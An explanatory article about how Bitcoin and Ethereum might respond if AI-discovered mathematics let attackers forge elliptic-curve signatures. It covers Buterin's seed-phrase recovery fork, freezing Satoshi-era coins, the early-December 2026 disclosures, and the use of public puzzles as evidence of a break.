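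Nobody is known to have used an AI to forge signatures on Bitcoin or Ethereum, but in early December 2026, AI companies, governments and blockchain developers all began preparing for the possibility.

### Why a forger looks like the owner

A wallet calculates the owner's public key from their private key using an elliptic curve. This calculation is easy, but nobody has publicly shown how to reverse it in a realistic time for the curves that wallets use. Other people use the public key to check the owner's signatures. Anyone who could calculate the private key from the public key could sign anything the owner could.

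Suppose a forger fakes Ana's signature and moves her 10 coins in the small ledger of Ana, Ben and Carla. The community discards the block containing the transfer, which returns Ana's coins, but a minute later the forger signs the same transfer again. Freezing the coins would stop the forger, but it would also stop Ana from spending them. And she can't easily prove she was robbed, because someone who sold coins and regretted it could tell the same story.

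A forger could also capture the network's decisions. In a DAO, it could vote with everyone's tokens, or ragequit on the members' behalf and collect their payouts. On a proof-of-stake network, it could sign votes for the validators. Two contradictory votes signed in an honest validator's name would trigger slashing and destroy that validator's deposit. Proof of work is less vulnerable to this kind of capture because miners compete with hashes. A forger could steal bitcoin but would still need machines to produce blocks.

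Moving to another network may not help. Bitcoin and Ethereum wallets use the same curve, secp256k1, so a method that broke it would work on both.

### Buterin's recovery fork

Buterin described a recovery plan in *How to hard-fork to save most users' funds in a quantum emergency* (2024). He imagined that thieves suddenly had quantum computers, which could reverse the elliptic-curve calculation but not a hash. Most wallets compute their private keys through a series of hashes from a seed phrase, a list of words that the owner writes down. The plan relies on this because a forger who works out a private key still can't recover the seed phrase.

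| Information | Does the owner know it? | Does the forger know it? |
|---|---|---|
| Seed phrase | Yes | No |
| Private key | Yes | Yes, once the public key is visible |
| Public key | Yes | Yes, after the owner's first transaction |
| Address (a hash of the public key) | Yes | Yes |

The recovery then has four steps:

1. The community stops the network and goes back to the point where large-scale theft became clear.
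2. New software rejects ordinary transactions, which rely on the old signatures.
3. The software accepts transactions from smart contract wallets, which are accounts with their own program for deciding who may spend the coins.
4. Owners prove that they know a secret from which an approved series of hashes produces the key to their address. The network then replaces the old signature check on that account with a new one of the owner's choice.

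The proof in the last step is a STARK, which lets others verify a claim without learning the secret behind it. The proof also specifies the account's new check, so a thief who intercepts it can't use it to install a different check. STARKs take up a lot of space, so Buterin suggests combining many owners' proofs into one.

### Who would get their coins back?

| Holder | Would the plan help? |
|---|---|
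| Has a seed phrase and has made transactions | Yes, the seed phrase still separates the owner from the forger |
| Has never signed anything with the account | The coins are already safe, because only the address is public |
| Has made transactions with a randomly chosen key, or has lost the seed phrase | No, the forger knows everything the owner knows |
| Keeps coins at an exchange | Only if the exchange can prove ownership and passes the coins on |
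| Has deposits in an application with its own vulnerable cryptography | Not by itself, because the plan repairs accounts rather than applications |

Buterin expected few users to lose their funds. One reply to his post objected that if thieves could already break keys quickly, nobody could tell a thief from an owner. That is true only of owners without a seed phrase. The number of people the plan would save also depends on the list of approved hashes, since an owner whose wallet used an unlisted method couldn't prove ownership until developers added it.

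The first step, choosing where the fork should start, may be the weakest. If a forger emptied 100,000 accounts in an hour, the right starting point would be obvious. But a forger could instead empty 50 accounts a day for six months, and each of the roughly 9,000 victims might seem to have been careless with a key. By the time anyone saw the pattern, restarting from before the thefts would cancel half a year of ordinary payments, and much of the stolen money would have left through bridges and exchanges, as it did in earlier rollbacks.

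The plan also restores only accounts. If the forger had forged validators' votes as well, the network would need a trustworthy list of validators before it could agree on any new block. People would have to settle that list outside the software. Validators could perhaps prove their identity with seed phrases too, but Buterin's post doesn't cover this.

Another reply describes research that could make forgeries easier to prove. Its author and two colleagues had designed wallets that hide a quantum-resistant key behind the ordinary one. They were also working on a "fail-stop" signature, which lets the real owner show that somebody else forged it. Such signatures would help with false claims of theft, but only for people who had adopted them before the attack.

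### Would it work against AI and ordinary computers?

Buterin's plan would work against any attack that breaks elliptic curves but not hashes, whatever kind of computer the attacker uses. But an attack that runs on ordinary computers could give much less warning. Few organizations could build a large quantum computer, and outsiders might notice one being built. A mathematical method found by an AI could spread as a file, and many thieves could run it on rented machines at the same time.

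The other difference is that researchers understand fairly well what a quantum computer could do to a hash, but they can't predict what new mathematics discovered by an AI might do. If the hashes that wallets used years ago also failed, owners would no longer have a secret that only they could prove they know.

### What has and hasn't been broken

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, but said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. These standards are designed to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their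 systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

Two days later, the New York Times reported that the weakness involved elliptic curves. According to Stone's *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness* (2026), one of the newspaper's sources said only a weaker version appeared vulnerable, and no laboratory or agency has said that Bitcoin's curve is affected.

Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reports the Foundation's warning that today's computers could attack a system used by privacy applications such as Tornado Cash. EconoTimes' *Tornado Cash Users Move Ether After BN254 Security Warning* (2026) identifies the curve involved as BN254. The Foundation said that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were safe. Validators' signatures use a different curve from ordinary wallets. Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin*, reports that Buterin no longer considers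 validators' cryptography comfortably safe, and that Ethereum's roadmap is shifting toward hashes.

| Cryptography | Where networks use it | Public position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BN254 | Tornado Cash and some other applications | The Ethereum Foundation calls it insecure against today's computers |
| secp256k1 | Bitcoin and Ethereum wallets | Nobody has announced a practical attack |
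| Validator signatures | Ethereum's proof of stake | Buterin sees less margin of safety, but nobody has announced a break |
| NIST's post-quantum standards | Possible replacements for current signatures | AI found a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer and isn't practical |

The last row refers to separate work that Anthropic announced on 30 November. According to the joint statement, the newer weaknesses are unrelated to it. There is also public theoretical work on elliptic curves. kjfriedo's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* reports that researchers in Bochum released a new method for ordinary computers in late October. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security* (2026) notes that a finding of this kind can't be used against current wallets with existing computing power.

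Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, thinks AI-driven mathematics could open a way to attack the cryptography behind Bitcoin and Ethereum with ordinary computers in 2027 or 2028. The Foundation has set up a team to study such attacks and given it access to undisclosed AI models. The Foundation aims to finish its post-quantum and AI-resistant upgrades by mid-2028, or sooner if possible. If an attack became possible at the start of 2027, Ethereum could be vulnerable for about 18 months before the upgrades arrived. A recovery fork would be most useful during that gap, and Buterin wrote in 2024 that developers could start building the infrastructure for one immediately.

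### Should holders move, or should networks change?

The Foundation urged Tornado Cash users to start withdrawing in the coming weeks, and some did. Haseeb Qureshi, who co-wrote the essay that called Ethereum unforkable, wants networks to change rather than rely on holders to move their funds.

Moving makes sense for Tornado Cash users, who can withdraw to an ordinary wallet that doesn't depend on BN254. But owners of ordinary wallets have no clearly safer place to go yet. Moving coins to a new address hides the new public key only until the owner spends from it. The move also reveals the old public key while the transaction waits for a block, typically about ten minutes on Bitcoin. A forger who could break the key in that time could send a competing payment with a higher fee. Stone advises ordinary holders that they have nothing to move today, and considers fake "migration" offers a bigger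 risk.

This supports Qureshi's position for most people. The network has to offer a new kind of signature before holders can move to it. Holders would then have to make the move themselves, which takes time. If 50 million accounts each needed one transaction and the network had room for 500,000 a day, the move would take at least 100 days, even if nobody used the network for anything else.

Bitcoin's developers have started on the first part. In *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* (3 December 2026), nine developers, including Poinsot, Fields and Sanders, promised draft proposals by the end of January 2027. They plan to include a post-quantum signature and at least one new type of output, the record that determines who can spend a coin. They said adoption would depend on Bitcoin's users. According to CoinLab's *BlackRock, Coinbase, Fidelity back Bitcoin post-quantum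 plan* (2026), a group whose members include those three companies will fund, review and test the proposals.

A draft is far from a working defense. According to one reply to the developers, changes to Bitcoin's rules usually take years. Even after a change, some owners will never move their coins, because they have died, lost their keys or stopped paying attention.

### Who may freeze the coins left behind?

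EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Developers Target End of January 2027 for Quantum-Resistant Proposals* (2026) estimates that 1.1 million bitcoin associated with Satoshi Nakamoto are in an early type of address that shows the public key. At the early December price of about $47,000, they are worth about $52 billion. A forger could take these coins without breaking any active user's key, and selling them could push down the price for everyone.

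A community could prevent this by refusing any payment from old addresses after a certain date. But that would take property from people who had done nothing wrong, and nobody can tell a lost coin from one whose owner is simply waiting. *Nine Bitcoin Developers Target January 2027 Deadline For Quantum-Resistant Signatures* (Prior, 2026) reports that Michael Saylor, whose company Strategy has invested heavily in bitcoin, rejects such a freeze.

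A recovery route like Buterin's would let owners with seed phrases prove their ownership and unlock their frozen coins, even years later. This probably wouldn't help Nakamoto, whose coins date from before wallets commonly used seed phrases. The network could instead limit how many old coins can move each day. That would slow a forger's sales, but the network would still treat the forger's claim to the coins as equal to the owner's.

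A majority of Bitcoin miners could impose a freeze through a soft fork, but that ability doesn't give them the right to decide on one. Todd proposed settling such disputes by a binding vote of coin holders, but a forger could vote with the coins in question. Large custodians could influence the decision through their money and their choice of branch. They can also move their customers' coins early, so they would lose little from a freeze, and it might support the price of what they hold.

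### Acting on secret evidence

Whether a freeze is worthwhile depends heavily on how likely an attack is. Suppose owners leave a million coins unmoved, and 10% of these belong to people who will want them later. A permanent freeze costs those people 100,000 coins. Let *p* be the probability that a forger would take all million coins if there were no freeze. Compared with not freezing, the freeze then costs those people an average of 100,000 · (1 − *p*) more coins and keeps an average of 1,000,000 · *p* coins from the forger.

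| Probability of an attack | Extra loss to owners from a freeze | Coins kept from the forger, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,000 | 10,000 |
| 9% | 91,000 | 90,000 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 500,000 |

If a coin the freeze takes from its owner counts as much as a coin it keeps from a forger, the freeze becomes worthwhile when the probability of forgery reaches about 9%. Someone who cares more about property rights would require a higher probability. People need to know whether the probability is closer to 1% or 50%, and those with the best evidence are keeping it secret.

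Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. The secrecy is sensible, because a published method could help thieves before anyone had time to prepare. But it means the people who would have to vote for a freeze, or run its software, must rely on others' judgment. The nine Bitcoin developers said they had no non-public information.

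Other warnings don't settle the question. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed and warned people about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" (RSA is another widely used system). That is good advice for a company that can replace its encryption without taking anyone's property, but weak grounds for freezing a stranger's savings. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that the week's mixed messages left even security experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was.

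Secret evidence also creates opportunities for abuse. Someone who knew about a coming announcement could sell bitcoin short. A captor could exaggerate the danger to get opponents' coins frozen, and the public could not check the claim. Bitcoin fell from about $59,500 around 1 December to about $47,000 after the warnings, so even a false alarm can do a lot of damage.

Public tests would provide better evidence. ecdlp.live's *How fast can you break an elliptic curve?* offers puzzles of increasing difficulty, including one on Bitcoin's curve. The general method it lists would take about 2^128 steps to solve that one. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need around 11 trillion years, so a correct answer would strongly suggest that someone had found a much better method. Anyone could check the answer quickly without learning how the solver found it.

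A laboratory could take part in such a test without publishing its method. Independent groups could jointly create a new puzzle whose answer none of them knew, and a correct solution from the laboratory would show that it could break that curve. But criminals would also learn from the demonstration that the curve could be broken. If thieves already had the method, the demonstration would come too late, since they would earn more by stealing than by solving puzzles. A laboratory that expected a break in a year but couldn't yet carry one out would have nothing to demonstrate.

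A network could agree in advance on different responses to different evidence. A credible private warning might justify releasing new signatures early and asking people to move to them. A solved public puzzle might trigger a short pause on old signatures, during which owners could use a recovery proof. Any permanent loss of access would require a longer public decision. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to switch algorithms as the real measure of readiness. For a blockchain, readiness includes deciding beforehand who can start the switch, because once an attack begins, a signed message from any of those people might be forged.
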